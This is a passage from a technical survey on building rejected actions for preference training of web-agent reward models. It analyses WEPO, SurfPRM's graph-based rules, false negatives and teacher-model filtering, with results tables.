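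Executing an alternative action tests more directly whether it works. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) does this for software agents. It returns to uncertain decisions in an agent's run, has the current policy choose a different action, and lets the policy continue to the end. It then credits the original action only with the difference between the two outcomes, so if both attempts succeed, the original action gains no preference over the alternative.

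However, a single attempt can be misleading about an action's quality, because the agent can recover from a poor action or fail later after a good one. The method also depends on restoring a software project to an earlier state, which is much harder on a live website, where the agent may already have submitted a form.

In each round of training, *PRO-CUA* has the current policy propose new actions for stored pages instead of using a fixed set of negatives, so the negatives reflect the policy's current mistakes. A process reward model labels these actions without executing them, and it can give a valid alternative a good score even if it differs from the recorded action. This requires a reward model that can already recognise valid alternatives, but one trained on sampled pairs has learned from data that labels some valid alternatives as rejected.

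## Rejected actions built from elements of the page

A program can build a rejected action without a language model by replacing the element in the recorded action with another from the same page. A page usually has dozens of links, buttons and fields, and most of them are useless for the next step of a given task. The replacement is certain to exist, and the swap takes almost no computation, but deciding which element to use is difficult.

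### Neighbours of the recorded element

In WEPO, Liu and colleagues take the positives from Mind2Web, where people labelled the right element and operation for each step. The negatives are elements close to the labelled one in the DOM, which is a tree because every element sits inside a larger one. To measure how close two elements are, they find the smallest element that contains both, called the lowest common ancestor, and count the levels from each of the two up to it. If $c$ is that ancestor of an element $e$ and the labelled element $\hat e$, the distance is

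$$d(e,\hat e) = \big[\text{depth}(e)-\text{depth}(c)\big] + \big[\text{depth}(\hat e)-\text{depth}(c)\big]$$

Suppose the search box and the search button in the camera shop both sit directly inside a form. The distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2. If the form sits directly inside the page header, and the "Gift cards" link is four levels below the same header, the link is at distance 2 + 4 = 6 from the search box. The search button would therefore become a negative before the link. Liu and colleagues expect nearby elements to have similar functions, so the model has to learn finer distinctions.

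The program cuts the page down to 50 candidate elements and their surroundings. It then builds a negative action from each of the three candidates closest to the labelled element and pairs it with the positive action for DPO training. If the positive is a click, the negatives are clicks too. If the positive enters text or selects an option, the program turns some of the negatives into clicks. The others presumably keep the original operation, so some of them would have the agent type into a button.

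The table gives the share of Mind2Web steps on which each trained model chose both the right element and the right operation.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.1% | – | – |
| Three random negatives per positive | 61.1% | 57.2% | 45.4% |
| Three closest negatives per positive | 63.5% | 59.5% | 48.4% |

Choosing close neighbours as negatives helped all three models, but for Llama-3-8B, random negatives already gave most of the improvement over imitation. On unfamiliar websites, replacing random negatives with the closest ones lowered that model's separate score for getting the operation and its text right from 77.1% to 71.9%.

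The number of negatives mattered more than their distance. Llama-3-8B got 56.6% of steps right with one random negative, 61.1% with three and 62.4% with five. It got 57.7% with one close negative and 63.5% with three. Liu and colleagues report no result for five close negatives. Their procedure updates the model once for every negative, so part of the gain from one to three may come from more training.

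In a further test, the program kept only ten candidate elements per page instead of 50. Accuracy fell to between 46.5% and 55.0%, depending on the test set, because the model that ranks the candidates left out the right element more often. When Liu and colleagues put the right element back, accuracy rose to between 85.4% and 88.7%. So the trained model was good at picking the right element from a short list, although some of the other nine may have been easy to rule out.

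None of these figures can show whether false negatives did any harm, because Mind2Web counts a step as correct only if the model picks the labelled element. A model that has learned to reject an equally good alternative doesn't score lower for it. It may even score higher if the people who labelled the test pages had the same habits as those who labelled the training pages.

WEPO does not check whether a rejected neighbour would also have worked, and the closest neighbours are the most likely to. A product link often contains a picture, and clicking the picture opens the link. If both are candidates, the picture is one level away from the link, the minimum distance for a negative, and clicking it has the same effect as clicking the link, which is the positive.

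### One graph for each website

With SurfPRM, Peng and colleagues also choose negatives from the page, but they use other runs on the same website to guess which elements are wrong. They start from the human demonstrations in the WebPRM Collection, which comprise 854 successful runs on 50 sites, with 9,497 recorded pages. A program merges each site's runs into a graph in which every interactive element is a node.

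To merge runs, the program has to recognise an element when it appears again. The identifiers in the accessibility tree change when the page reloads, so the search box that is [423] in one run may be [517] in the next. SurfPRM therefore describes each element by its website and page address, its role and name, the elements that contain it, its position among siblings with the same role, and what it contains. Elements with the same description become one node.

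The graph has two kinds of edges. Containment edges link each interactive element to the nearest interactive element that contains it, such as an option to its drop-down menu, ignoring any lists or other layout elements in between. Transition edges record the order of actions in successful runs. If someone typed into the search box and then pressed the search button, an edge leads from the box to the button. Scrolling, going back and answering the user have no target element, so the program gives them placeholder nodes to keep the sequence unbroken.

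These graphs are sparse. An average site has 17 runs and 2,324 elements, but only 135 transition edges and 31 containment edges. All sites together have 116,182 elements and 8,271 edges. Each edge connects only two nodes, so at least 86% of the elements have no edge. The runs also overlap little. The 9,497 steps in 854 runs can produce at most 8,643 transitions, and 6,739 remained after the program removed duplicates, so at most 22% of the transitions repeated an earlier one.

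### The six rules

For each recorded step, six rules select candidate elements from the graph for negatives. A candidate must be on the current page and differ from the recorded element. The negative uses the action people most often performed on that element in the recorded runs. If nobody used the element, the program uses the obvious action for its role, such as clicking a link.

| Rule | Element it proposes | Example from Peng and colleagues | Final pairs |
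|---|---|---|---|
| Structurally near | One within five containment edges of the right element | "Feb 25" instead of "Jan 28" in JetBlue's calendar | 223 |
| Textually near, graph-distant | One with text at least 75% similar, but more than four edges away or not connected | The 1984 film *Dune* instead of the 2021 one on Rotten Tomatoes | 5,022 |
| Repeat past | The target of one of the last five actions, if the page address is the same | Hovering over an artist's profile again on SoundCloud | 166 |
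| Act too early | The target of one of the next five actions, if the page address is the same | Pressing Amazon's search button before typing anything | 304 |
| Away from goal | One farther than the right element from the last element used in the run | A promotional item instead of the search button at Micro Center | 4,020 |
| Create a cycle | One from which recorded transitions lead back to a recent target | IMDb's home logo while search suggestions are open | 86 |

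The rules produced 31,648 negatives, of which 31,400 could be matched to a single element on the page. Peng and colleagues drew 10,000 at random and had a larger model check the labels, which left 9,821 pairs.

Two rules, "textually near, graph-distant" and "away from goal", supply 92% of these pairs, partly because the graph is sparse. Both accept elements with or without edges, and most elements have none. "Structurally near" and "create a cycle" need an element that has edges, while "repeat past" and "act too early" need one that the same run used and that is still in view.

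For the text rule, Peng and colleagues exclude elements within four edges of the right one in the graph, because these often belong to a valid route with several steps. The exclusion never applies to elements without edges, even if they belong to such a route. In practice, the rule mostly finds elements with similar text.

Building rejected actions from elements of the page can produce very good negatives. A page of search results may have ten "Add to Cart" buttons, only one of which belongs to the product the user wants, and a judge has to read the page to tell them apart. But many sites repeat a link in the top menu and the footer. Both links have the same text and either one works, yet this method can label one of them as rejected.

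"Act too early" has a different weakness, because a run records the order one person chose but doesn't show whether that order was necessary. The rule correctly rejects clicking the search button before entering a query. But if someone booking a flight fills in the departure airport and then the destination, the rule also proposes filling in the destination first as a negative, even though that would work just as well on most sites.

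### "Away from goal" on a site with few runs

The rule with the second-largest yield takes the last element used in a run as the goal. It counts the edges between the right element and the goal, and proposes elements that are farther from the goal. An element with no route to the goal counts as infinitely far.

Suppose the camera shop has a single recorded run, in which someone put a Sony camera in the cart. They typed into the search box, pressed the search button, opened a product from the results and clicked "Add to Cart". The search box is three edges from the goal. "Gift cards" and the newsletter box have no edges, so the rule correctly proposes them as rejected actions. But it also proposes "Cameras", which would have led to the same product, because nobody clicked it. With only one run, almost any element the run didn't use qualifies, so the rule is hardly different from picking elements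 at random.

A second run can correct this if another person clicked "Cameras", opened the same Sony and added it to the cart. "Cameras" is then two edges from the goal, closer than the search box, so the rule no longer proposes it as a rejected action. But if the second person bought a Canon instead, the run doesn't help. The Canon's "Add to Cart" button is on a page with a different address, so it is a different node, and the graph still has no shorter route from "Cameras" to the Sony.

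The rule therefore needs runs that reach the same place by different routes. Such runs are probably rare, because each site has 17 runs, each for a different task, and so few transitions repeat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the graph only suggests plausible alternatives and doesn't prove that an unobserved path fails.

Even so, most of the proposed rejections are probably correct, because most elements of a page don't help with a given task. When people checked 100 of the finished pairs, 12 of the rejected actions were valid alternatives, compared with 30 of 100 in the sampled data.

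On a page with a hundred elements, nearly all would count as unconnected, but the six rules together yielded only about 3.3 proposals per recorded page, so the program presumably keeps just a few. How it chooses them may matter as much as the rule itself, because keeping elements that relate to the task would give much harder negatives than keeping random ones.

### Mistakes that these pairs leave out

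SurfPRM raised the share of minimal pairs from 24.19% in the sampled data to 74.60%, and none of its negatives refers to an element that is not on the page. But it introduced a new cue, because its rules never produce scrolling, going back or answering as a negative, although such an action is the positive in 16.6% of the pairs. Whenever one of the two actions has no target element, it is the preferred one, and a judge can learn this without reading the page.

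A similar cue appears in the pairs whose two actions both have targets but differ in type, which number about 910 (9.1% of the 10,000 candidates). In at least 760 of them, the rejected action is a click and the preferred one is something else, most often `fill`.

An agent can scroll past the information it needs, or answer before it has found anything. These pairs never include such an action as the rejected one, so a judge trained only on them might learn to favour it. That could be one reason why training on SurfPRM's pairs did not improve performance on the part of the test set that isn't minimal pairs.

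The data also contains no negatives that enter the wrong text in the right field, because every rule excludes the recorded element. For example, no pair compares `fill('423', 'Sony camera')` with `fill('423', 'Canon camera')`, even though such a pair would satisfy the definition of a minimal pair. Only 68 of the 9,821 negatives enter any text. For most of these 68, nobody had typed into the field in a comparable situation, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write a plausible entry.

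Sampled negatives can include all of these mistakes, because a model that proposes actions freely will sometimes scroll, stop too soon or type the wrong query. The two ways of making negatives could therefore complement each other.

### How much does the graph contribute?

To test whether the graph matters, Peng and colleagues used a version that takes negatives from single pages, without information from other runs. A 3B model trained on the resulting pairs reached 75.50% pairwise accuracy, compared with 80.65% for one trained on SurfPRM's pairs, although the two sets had about the same share of minimal pairs.

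But the 5.15-point difference depends heavily on how the scores are averaged. Peng and colleagues give equal weight to three parts of WebPRMBench. Zhang and colleagues included 201 steps from WebArena and 212 from WorkArena but only 30 from AssistantBench, and those 30 steps account for 5.0 of the 5.15 points. On WebArena, the version without the graph scored higher, 84.45% against 81.59%.

The next table adds results calculated from the published scores, with every step counted equally. A model gets a step right if it ranks the positive action above all four negative ones.

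| Training pairs | Pairwise, average of the three parts | Pairwise, all pairs together | Steps won, out of 443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5% | 70.1% | 148 |
| Sampled from language models | 74.2% | 76.1% | 198 |
| Single pages, no graph | 75.5% | 77.5% | 206 |
| SurfPRM, all six rules | 80.7% | 78.8% | 217 |
| Only the two "near" rules | 76.9% | 77.5% | 217 |
| Only "repeat past" and "act too early" | 72.8% | 70.5% | 157 |
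| Only "away from goal" and "create a cycle" | 78.0% | 77.8% | 191 |

Counted this way, the graph's advantage shrinks to 1.3 points, or 11 steps, which could be chance. The version without the graph also scores higher than the sampled pairs on both measures, whereas in the equally weighted averages it scores lower than them on best-of-N accuracy. So the evidence for choosing negatives from the page is somewhat stronger than the published averages suggest, and the evidence for the graph is weaker.

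If the graph does help, one possible reason is that it produces fewer false negatives, since it can keep an element out of the rejected actions when another run used it on the way to the same goal. Peng and colleagues didn't check the other version by hand, so its number of false negatives is unknown. The only hint that it had more is a faint one from its final count of 9,643 pairs. If it too began with 10,000 candidates, the checking model removed 357, about twice the 179 it removed from SurfPRM's.

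The last three rows of the table, also from Peng and colleagues, don't quite support their conclusion, drawn from averages, that all three groups of rules are necessary. The two "near" rules alone won as many steps as the full mixture with a little over half the pairs, though their pairwise accuracy was lower. Since 96% of those pairs come from the text rule, much of the benefit seems to come from comparing the text of elements on a page.

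The poor result for "repeat past" and "act too early" is hard to interpret. These rules supplied only 470 pairs, and Peng and colleagues repeated them many times to match the training of the other groups, so the model may have memorised them. A better test would train on the mixture with one group removed.

### Hard negatives and false negatives

All these rules try to find negatives that a judge could easily confuse with the positive. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why such hard negatives are valuable. In training, the force with which a pair pushes the two scores apart is proportional to

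$$1 - \sigma\big(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)\big)$$

which is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. If the positive already leads by 4, this is about 0.02, and the pair teaches almost nothing. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5, and the pair pushes nearly 28 times as hard.

A false negative produces the same large update, but in the wrong direction. Its two actions are about equally good, so an accurate judge will give them similar scores even after much training. As the judge improves, it scores the actions in correctly labelled pairs further apart, and mislabelled pairs make up more of those it still scores similarly. SurfPRM's judge writes a verdict instead of computing scores, but it also learns most from the verdicts to which it assigns low probability.

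The same problem arises in training search engines. Developers train them on questions paired with relevant and irrelevant passages, and look for irrelevant passages that resemble the relevant ones. According to the survey *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), some of the passages found this way are relevant but unlabelled, and training on them as irrelevant can severely reduce performance. One remedy is to rescore the passages chosen as irrelevant with a slower, more accurate model and remove the doubtful ones.

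Correcting the labels can also work. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used language models to find relevant passages among the hard negatives and relabelled them as positives. On BEIR, a collection of search tests, this improved two retrieval models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on a 100-point measure of how well the top ten results are ranked. The gain was 1.7 to 1.8 points on a second benchmark, which supplied no training data. Something similar should be possible for web agents. If "Cameras" is a valid choice, it could become a second positive, paired with "Gift cards" and the newsletter box as negatives.

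The trade-off is worse for some kinds of closeness than for others. The best negatives look like the positive but have a different effect. For example, the links to the two *Dune* films have nearly the same text but open different pages, and only one is right for the instruction. A menu link and its copy in the footer also have the same text, but they open the same page.

A program can measure how similar two elements look from the page alone. Comparing their effects is harder because it requires trying both elements or having runs that already used them. SurfPRM's graph estimates effects from recorded runs, but most elements weren't used in any. For links, a simpler check would be to compare their addresses and drop any pair that shares one. This would catch the copy in the footer but not the "Cameras" link, which leads to the same product by another route.

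## Rejected actions that would also have worked

Nobody executes the rejected actions, so the definition of a false negative has to cover untried actions. The number of false negatives people find depends on the definition they choose.

### Ties and reversals

Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and a policy $\pi$ then carries on until the run ends. Let $n$ be the number of steps from $a$ to the end, counting $a$ itself. A failed run scores 0 and a successful one scores $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that longer runs earn a little less. The value of the action is its expected score:

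$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,n}\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{success}]\big]$$

*GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's objective in much the same way and notes that with $\gamma=1$ this objective is the expected success rate.

Let $\Delta = Q^{\pi}(s,a^+) - Q^{\pi}(s,a^-)$ and choose a small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The preference label is correct if $\Delta > \varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the pair is a tie. If $\Delta < -\varepsilon$, the rejected action is better and the pair is a reversal. Ties and reversals are both false negatives.

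The next table applies this to the camera example, with the search as the positive action. The chances of success are invented, and I set $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Next action | Steps to finish | Chance of success | Value | Label if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the query into the search box | 3 | 95% | 0.81 | (positive) |
| Click "Cameras" | 2 | 95% | 0.86 | Tie |
| Click the search box first | 4 | 95% | 0.77 | Tie |
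| Click "Gift cards" | 5 | 90% | 0.70 | Correct |
| Type the query into the newsletter box | 4 | 80% | 0.65 | Correct |

If the recorded run had taken the detour through "Gift cards" and a model had proposed the search, the pair would be a reversal, with 0.70 for the positive and 0.81 for the negative. The click on "Cameras" is better than the search by 0.043, so a tolerance of 0.04 would make it a reversal too.

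Without a penalty for extra steps, nearly every action would have the same value for an agent that always recovers from its mistakes, and only irreversible errors such as a wrong purchase would count as worse. An action's value also depends on the policy. A weak agent may do well with a search box but fail to navigate a menu of departments, in which case searching is the better action for that agent, though not for a stronger one.

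### How two actions come to be equally good

Some steps can be done in either order. A person shopping for a laptop may filter by brand and then by price range, but the reverse order takes the same number of steps and gives the same results. Kim and colleagues addressed this problem in their reward model, which checks an agent's progress against a list of subgoals. They merged items such as "filter A" and "filter B" into a single item, "filtering", to make the list less sensitive to order. The rejected actions in their data are still sensitive to order because each is compared with a single recorded step. SurfPRM's "act too early" rule also creates a small number of these ties between equally good actions.

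Two controls may also have the same effect. Pressing Enter in a search box, for example, usually does the same thing as clicking the button beside it. But two actions on the same element can have different effects. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to open a user's to-do list on GitLab and could either click the link or hover over it. Their judge preferred hovering because it seemed less committal, but hovering did nothing on that page. The accessibility tree doesn't record how an element responds to each kind of action, so neither a program nor a model can tell from the tree whether two actions will have the same effect.

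Different routes to one page are harder to classify because they often differ in length. In another GitLab case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has to create a milestone and can reach the page directly through the "Issues" menu item or by a detour through "Project information". They describe the paths as equivalent, yet treat choosing "Project information" as an error. Both descriptions make sense, since the routes are equivalent if only success counts, but the detour is slightly worse if fewer steps are better. If the recorded route is the longer one, the shorter route becomes the rejected action, which reverses the preference.

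Preparatory clicks, such as clicking a text box before filling it, usually add at most one step. Some systems require them because they type into whichever element has the cursor. BrowserGym's `fill` command specifies its target element, so the click is unnecessary but harmless there.

Scrolling and looking around are the hardest actions to judge because their value depends on what the agent learns, as in the earlier return policy example. The person who recorded the run may have known where to look from a previous visit. Someone labeling the pair afterwards has to estimate what an agent without that knowledge should do.

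### How often is there more than one valid action?

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, gave an early sign of how common valid alternatives are by scoring four agents in two ways on 90 tasks from Mind2Web. On saved pages, an agent had to match the recorded action at every step. On the live websites, a person watched the agent and judged whether it had completed the task.

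| Agent | Saved pages, no mismatch allowed | Saved pages, one mismatch allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4V, choosing elements from a list | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4V, with a person locating the element it describes | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks with several viable plans, only one of which was recorded. That probably explains a large part of it, but an agent on a live site can also make a real mistake and correct it, which the test on saved pages doesn't allow. The gap therefore overstates how often a mismatch was a valid alternative. FLAN-T5-XL (first row), which had learned from the same annotators' runs, gained the least from the move to live sites. It beat GPT-4 on saved pages and lost to it on live ones, as we would expect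 if scoring agents against a recording partly rewards them for sharing the annotators' habits.

These agents are now old, but *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) counts valid actions directly, in phone apps. The researchers took recorded runs and had two language models list every action that could reasonably advance the task on each screen. Annotators added missing actions and removed wrong ones, and three of them checked each step and decided by majority. The 4,173 screens had 12,339 valid actions in total, an average of 2.95 per screen.

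Im and colleagues conclude that a test with one accepted action has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid choice. That figure, $1 - 1/2.95$, assumes that agents choose evenly among the valid actions, but in practice people and models often agree on the most obvious one. Even so, the test with one accepted action per step passed only 16.2% of one agent's attempts, while human judges passed 32.3%. Accepting any of the listed actions raised the test's pass rate to 34.0%.

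That last number is close to the human one only on average. On the most complex screens, the test that accepted every listed action passed 47.9% of tasks, while the human judges passed 17.4%. Im and colleagues explain that the test puts the agent back on the recorded route, which is usually the shortest, after each valid choice. An agent that picks a valid but roundabout action therefore never has to complete the longer route. Many of the 2.95 actions can thus lead to success but are worse than the recorded action by the definition above.

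Their counts also suggest why the method of choosing negatives matters so much. Screens had about 36.5 elements on average. If each of the other 1.95 valid actions uses a different element, a randomly drawn replacement element would be valid about 5% of the time. A language model asked for a sensible next step will choose a valid element far more often.

Tests of whole runs can also reject solutions that work. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two annotators checked desktop runs that the test scripts of the OSWorld-Verified benchmark had marked as failures. One found 37 runs that had in fact succeeded, and the other found 35. The scripts were wrong mostly because the task allowed several solutions or was ambiguous. For example, the agent sometimes used shell commands when the script was written for the graphical interface.

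### The audit of two datasets

The only published count of valid rejected actions in web preference pairs comes from the manual check by Peng and colleagues mentioned earlier. Among 100 pairs drawn at random from each dataset, the rejected action was a valid alternative in 30 of WebArbiter's pairs and 12 of SurfPRM's.

With samples this small, the 95% intervals are wide, about 22% to 40% for WebArbiter and 7% to 20% for SurfPRM. A real difference is likely. Peng and colleagues describe a 2.5-fold reduction, but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 1.4-fold to 4.6-fold.

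They were also auditing their own data and a competitor's. They don't report who the checkers were, whether the checkers knew which dataset a pair came from, or how often two of them agreed. Many of these judgments are close, as in the milestone example, so a checker who knew the source could unintentionally shift the counts by several pairs. An independent audit that hid each pair's source from the checkers would take only a few hundred judgments.

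Peng and colleagues report one total for all "valid alternatives", which may be better than the recorded action, equally good, or somewhat worse but still workable. When the alternative is worse, the preference label is right. The percentages may therefore overstate the share of false negatives in the stricter sense, meaning rejected actions that are at least as good as the recorded one. Any overstatement probably affects both datasets.

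### Rules for each type of action

The 30% remained after Kim and colleagues' rules filtered the WebPRM Collection, the source of WebArbiter's pairs. The rules depend on the type of the recorded action. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Recorded action | Proposals that become negatives | A valid alternative that slips through |
|---|---|---|
| `scroll` | Any other type of action | Clicking a menu link that leads straight to the information |
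| `goto`, which opens an address | Any other type of action | Clicking a link to the same address |
| `send_msg_to_user` | Any other type of action, and answers that GPT-4o finds wrong | Opening one more page to confirm the answer |
| `drag_and_drop` | Anything except dragging, scrolling or hovering | Typing a price into the field beside a slider |
| `click` | Clicks on other elements, unless they are equivalent | Choosing the price filter before the brand filter |
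| `fill` | Other fields or unrelated text, but not a click on the same field | Clicking "Cameras" instead of searching |

The rules handle preparatory clicks well because a program can detect when a click and a `fill` have the same target. They handle differences in route and order much less well. To determine that "Cameras" leads to a Sony, the program would need the contents of the next page, but it compares only the two commands. The rule for clicks makes an exception for equivalent elements, but Kim and colleagues don't explain how the program identifies them.

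The first two rows are the weakest because they rely on a difference in type as proof of a mistake. Scrolling is one of the three most common actions in the recorded runs, so the first row probably lets through many errors. Kim and colleagues write that the filter "cannot guarantee correctness in all cases" and leave improvements to later work.

### Human review

After applying the rules, Kim and colleagues checked their test set by hand. Zhang and colleagues did the same for WebPRMBench and discarded any negative that still looked as if it might work.

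People are fairly well suited to this task. In pilot studies, Im and colleagues found that annotators had trouble listing valid actions from scratch but were good at removing wrong ones from a list. Reviewers of rejected actions also start from a list, but they have to predict what an unexecuted action would do, and a reviewer who doesn't know the site may not realise that a second menu leads to the same page. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often reviewers disagreed or how many false negatives remained.

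Even a low rate of valid alternatives among the negatives would matter for best-of-N accuracy, which depends on all four negatives of a step. If 5% of the negatives were valid, independently of one another, about 19% of the steps would contain at least one.

Discarding doubtful cases makes the test cleaner, but also easier, because an action that looks as if it might work is the kind an agent is likely to take by mistake. Stricter reviewers strengthen both effects.

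Review on this scale is feasible for a benchmark with 4,600 negatives. The WebPRM Collection has 30,960 negatives, and reviewing each one once at one minute apiece would take over 500 hours, not including time to check the reviewers' work.

### Distance in the graph

SurfPRM partly guards against rejecting actions that would also have worked by excluding elements within four edges of the recorded target in its graph. This exclusion applies only to the similar-text rule, which supplied about half of the pairs. The "away from goal" rule, which supplied most of the others, has no such exclusion.

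For parallel routes, the safeguard also depends on whether distance takes the direction of edges into account, which Peng and colleagues' definitions don't specify. Suppose one person reached a camera through a "Cameras" link in the menu, and another through one in the footer. Neither link leads to the other, and they share only their destination. If the program follows edges in the direction of the recorded actions, it finds no path between the links, treats them as distant and may label one as rejected. If it ignores direction, they are two edges apart and the exclusion works.

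The more basic limitation is that each run in SurfPRM's source data was made for a different task. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, has annotators record several valid runs of the same task. A program then merges the runs into a graph in which any route to the final state counts as a success. With such data, SurfPRM could avoid rejecting any action that someone had used from the same page for the same purpose. But the recording would cost several times as much, and routes that nobody took would still be treated as mistakes.

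### A teacher model with five attempts

The last filter in SurfPRM is a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Peng and colleagues call the teacher. It receives the instruction, the page, the history, the addresses and the two actions in random order. It has to compare the two actions and name the better one, and it can't call them equal.

The program queries the teacher about each pair up to five times. It keeps the pair as soon as a verdict matches the label and drops it if none matches. Of 10,000 pairs, 9,528 passed on the first attempt, 293 passed on a later one, and 179 failed all five. The procedure took 11,210 calls and cost about $335.

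Let $p$ be the probability that a single verdict agrees with the label. If the attempts are independent, a pair survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

If the teacher finds the two actions equally good, $p = 0.5$ and the pair stays in the data with probability $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. If the teacher prefers the rejected action 99 times in 100, the pair stays only 5% of the time. The check therefore removes most clear reversals and keeps most ties. It also keeps many fairly clear reversals, since a pair on which the teacher contradicts the label nine times in ten still has a 41% chance of staying.

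If the audit's 12% rate holds across the 9,821 remaining pairs, about 1,180 of them are false negatives. Even if all 179 discarded pairs were false negatives, the teacher removed only about 13% of the false negatives, and their share before the check was at most 13.6%. Almost all of the difference between WebArbiter's 30% and SurfPRM's 12% must therefore come from how Peng and colleagues chose the negatives rather than from the teacher's check.

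The pass counts also show that the coin-flip calculation makes the teacher look better than it is. If the pairs that failed the first attempt had been evenly balanced, half of those remaining would have passed at each retry. The actual shares were 36%, 22%, 17% and 9%, so the teacher consistently contradicted the label on many of these pairs. Only 293 of the surviving pairs had ever received a contrary verdict, so at least 890 of the estimated 1,180 false negatives must have passed at the first attempt. At the lower end of the audit's interval, the number is still about 400.

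The teacher regularly sides with the label even when both actions work. The low sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes a model's answers less variable, probably contributes. For a choice between two words, it raises a 60% preference to about 88%, so a slight preference for the recorded action becomes a fairly stable verdict. The recorded action may also be the more conventional one, which a language model would tend to prefer. Some of the alternatives that the human checkers accepted may really have been a little worse, in which case the teacher was right. A habit of favouring whichever action comes first can't explain the pattern, because the order is random and the habit would go against the label half the time.

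### Other ways to count the votes

To help judge whether a stricter vote would have worked better, the table gives the share of pairs that each rule would keep if the teacher gave five independent verdicts.

| Verdicts that agree with the label, on average | Kept if at least one agrees | Kept if most agree | Kept if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, an obvious mistake | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 90%, a subtle mistake | 100% | 99% | 59% |
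| 50%, a tie | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 10%, a reversal | 41% | 1% | 0% |

Majority voting is clearly better than Peng and colleagues' rule at removing reversals, and it loses almost no correct pairs. But it keeps half of the ties, and these look no different from the ones it drops. Unanimity removes nearly all the ties but also discards 41% of the subtle mistakes, which are the most important pairs for training a judge. At about three cents per call, a majority of five would have cost at least $900 for 10,000 pairs, and unanimity up to $1,500. Both are modest compared with the cost of recording the demonstrations.

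Voting cannot identify ties when the teacher consistently agrees with the label. If Peng and colleagues had dropped every pair on which the teacher's first verdict contradicted the label, they would have lost 472 pairs instead of 179. By the audit's central estimate, at least 9% of the remaining pairs would still have been false negatives, compared with 12% now. Collecting all five votes for every pair might have done somewhat better by revealing inconsistent verdicts on pairs that passed the first vote.

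Asking separate questions about the two actions may reveal more than repeating one question. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) does this for whole runs. Several models score each run, and two runs can form a pair only if their median scores differ by at least one point. A separate model then compares the runs directly, and the pair stays only if this comparison agrees with the scores. The judging models are also different from the ones that produced the runs. Requiring a score gap between single actions would remove many ties before any vote, if the teacher gives "Cameras" and the search box similar scores when it sees each one alone.

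All of these filters discard ties. *Guides That Cause Actions* (2026) likewise excludes steps with disputed labels from its test of whether a web agent chose the right element. An alternative for training data is to keep such pairs and label them as ties. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) does this in experiments with simulated annotators. If two clips of behaviour have nearly the same return, the pair gets the label 0.5 instead of 0 or 1, which trains a Bradley–Terry model to give both clips equal scores. If both clips are poor, the pair gets no label. Leaving poor pairs unlabelled would also suit web data, where a recorded detour may be paired with an equally useless alternative.

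A tie label would keep the information that two different-looking actions are both fine, which is lost when the pair is discarded. But if the teacher calls every difficult pair a tie, a judge trained on its labels learns to rate the right *Dune* film and the wrong one equally. The simulated annotators avoid this because they have access to the true return of each clip and can compare the difference with a fixed threshold. A teacher that reads a web page doesn't have true returns, and in close cases the only way to get them would be to execute both actions.

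## What training on the pairs teaches a model

Even a well-filtered set of pairs contains ties, where both actions are equally good but the recorded one is labeled as preferred. What a model learns from these ties depends partly on the training objective, but more on where the two actions came from.

### Four training objectives

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns its scores $r(s,a)$ by minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

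$$-\log \sigma\big(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-)\big)$$

DPO applies the same loss to a policy. It assumes that we want a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. For a given reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\, e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

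*Direct Preference Optimization* solves this equation for the reward, which gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every action in the state. That term cancels when we subtract one score from the other, so the loss for a pair contains only probabilities that the two models can compute:

$$\mathcal{L}(a^+,a^-) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right)$$

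Liu and colleagues train WEPO with this loss. They set $\beta$ to 0.95 and use a copy of the pretrained model as the reference.

Web-Shepherd, the reward model of Kim and colleagues, judges one action at a time. It reads a checklist of subgoals, the page and the action, and learns by ordinary next-word prediction to write some feedback followed by a judgment. To turn the judgment into a number, the software reads off the probabilities that the model gives to the words "Yes" and "In Progress" for each of the $L$ items on the checklist:

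$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_l(\text{In Progress})\Big]$$

It then averages this number over several samples of the feedback. Suppose the checklist for the camera search has two items, finding Sony cameras and opening a product page. If the model gives "In Progress" a probability of 0.8 on the first item, and otherwise answers "No", the action scores 0.2. Filling the search box directly and clicking it first could both score 0.2, so this format allows ties.

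WebArbiter reads both actions and writes a justification that ends in a verdict. Zhang and colleagues first train it to reproduce justifications written by o3, a stronger model. These justifications derive principles from the task and compare the actions against them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, WebArbiter writes its own justifications and receives +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

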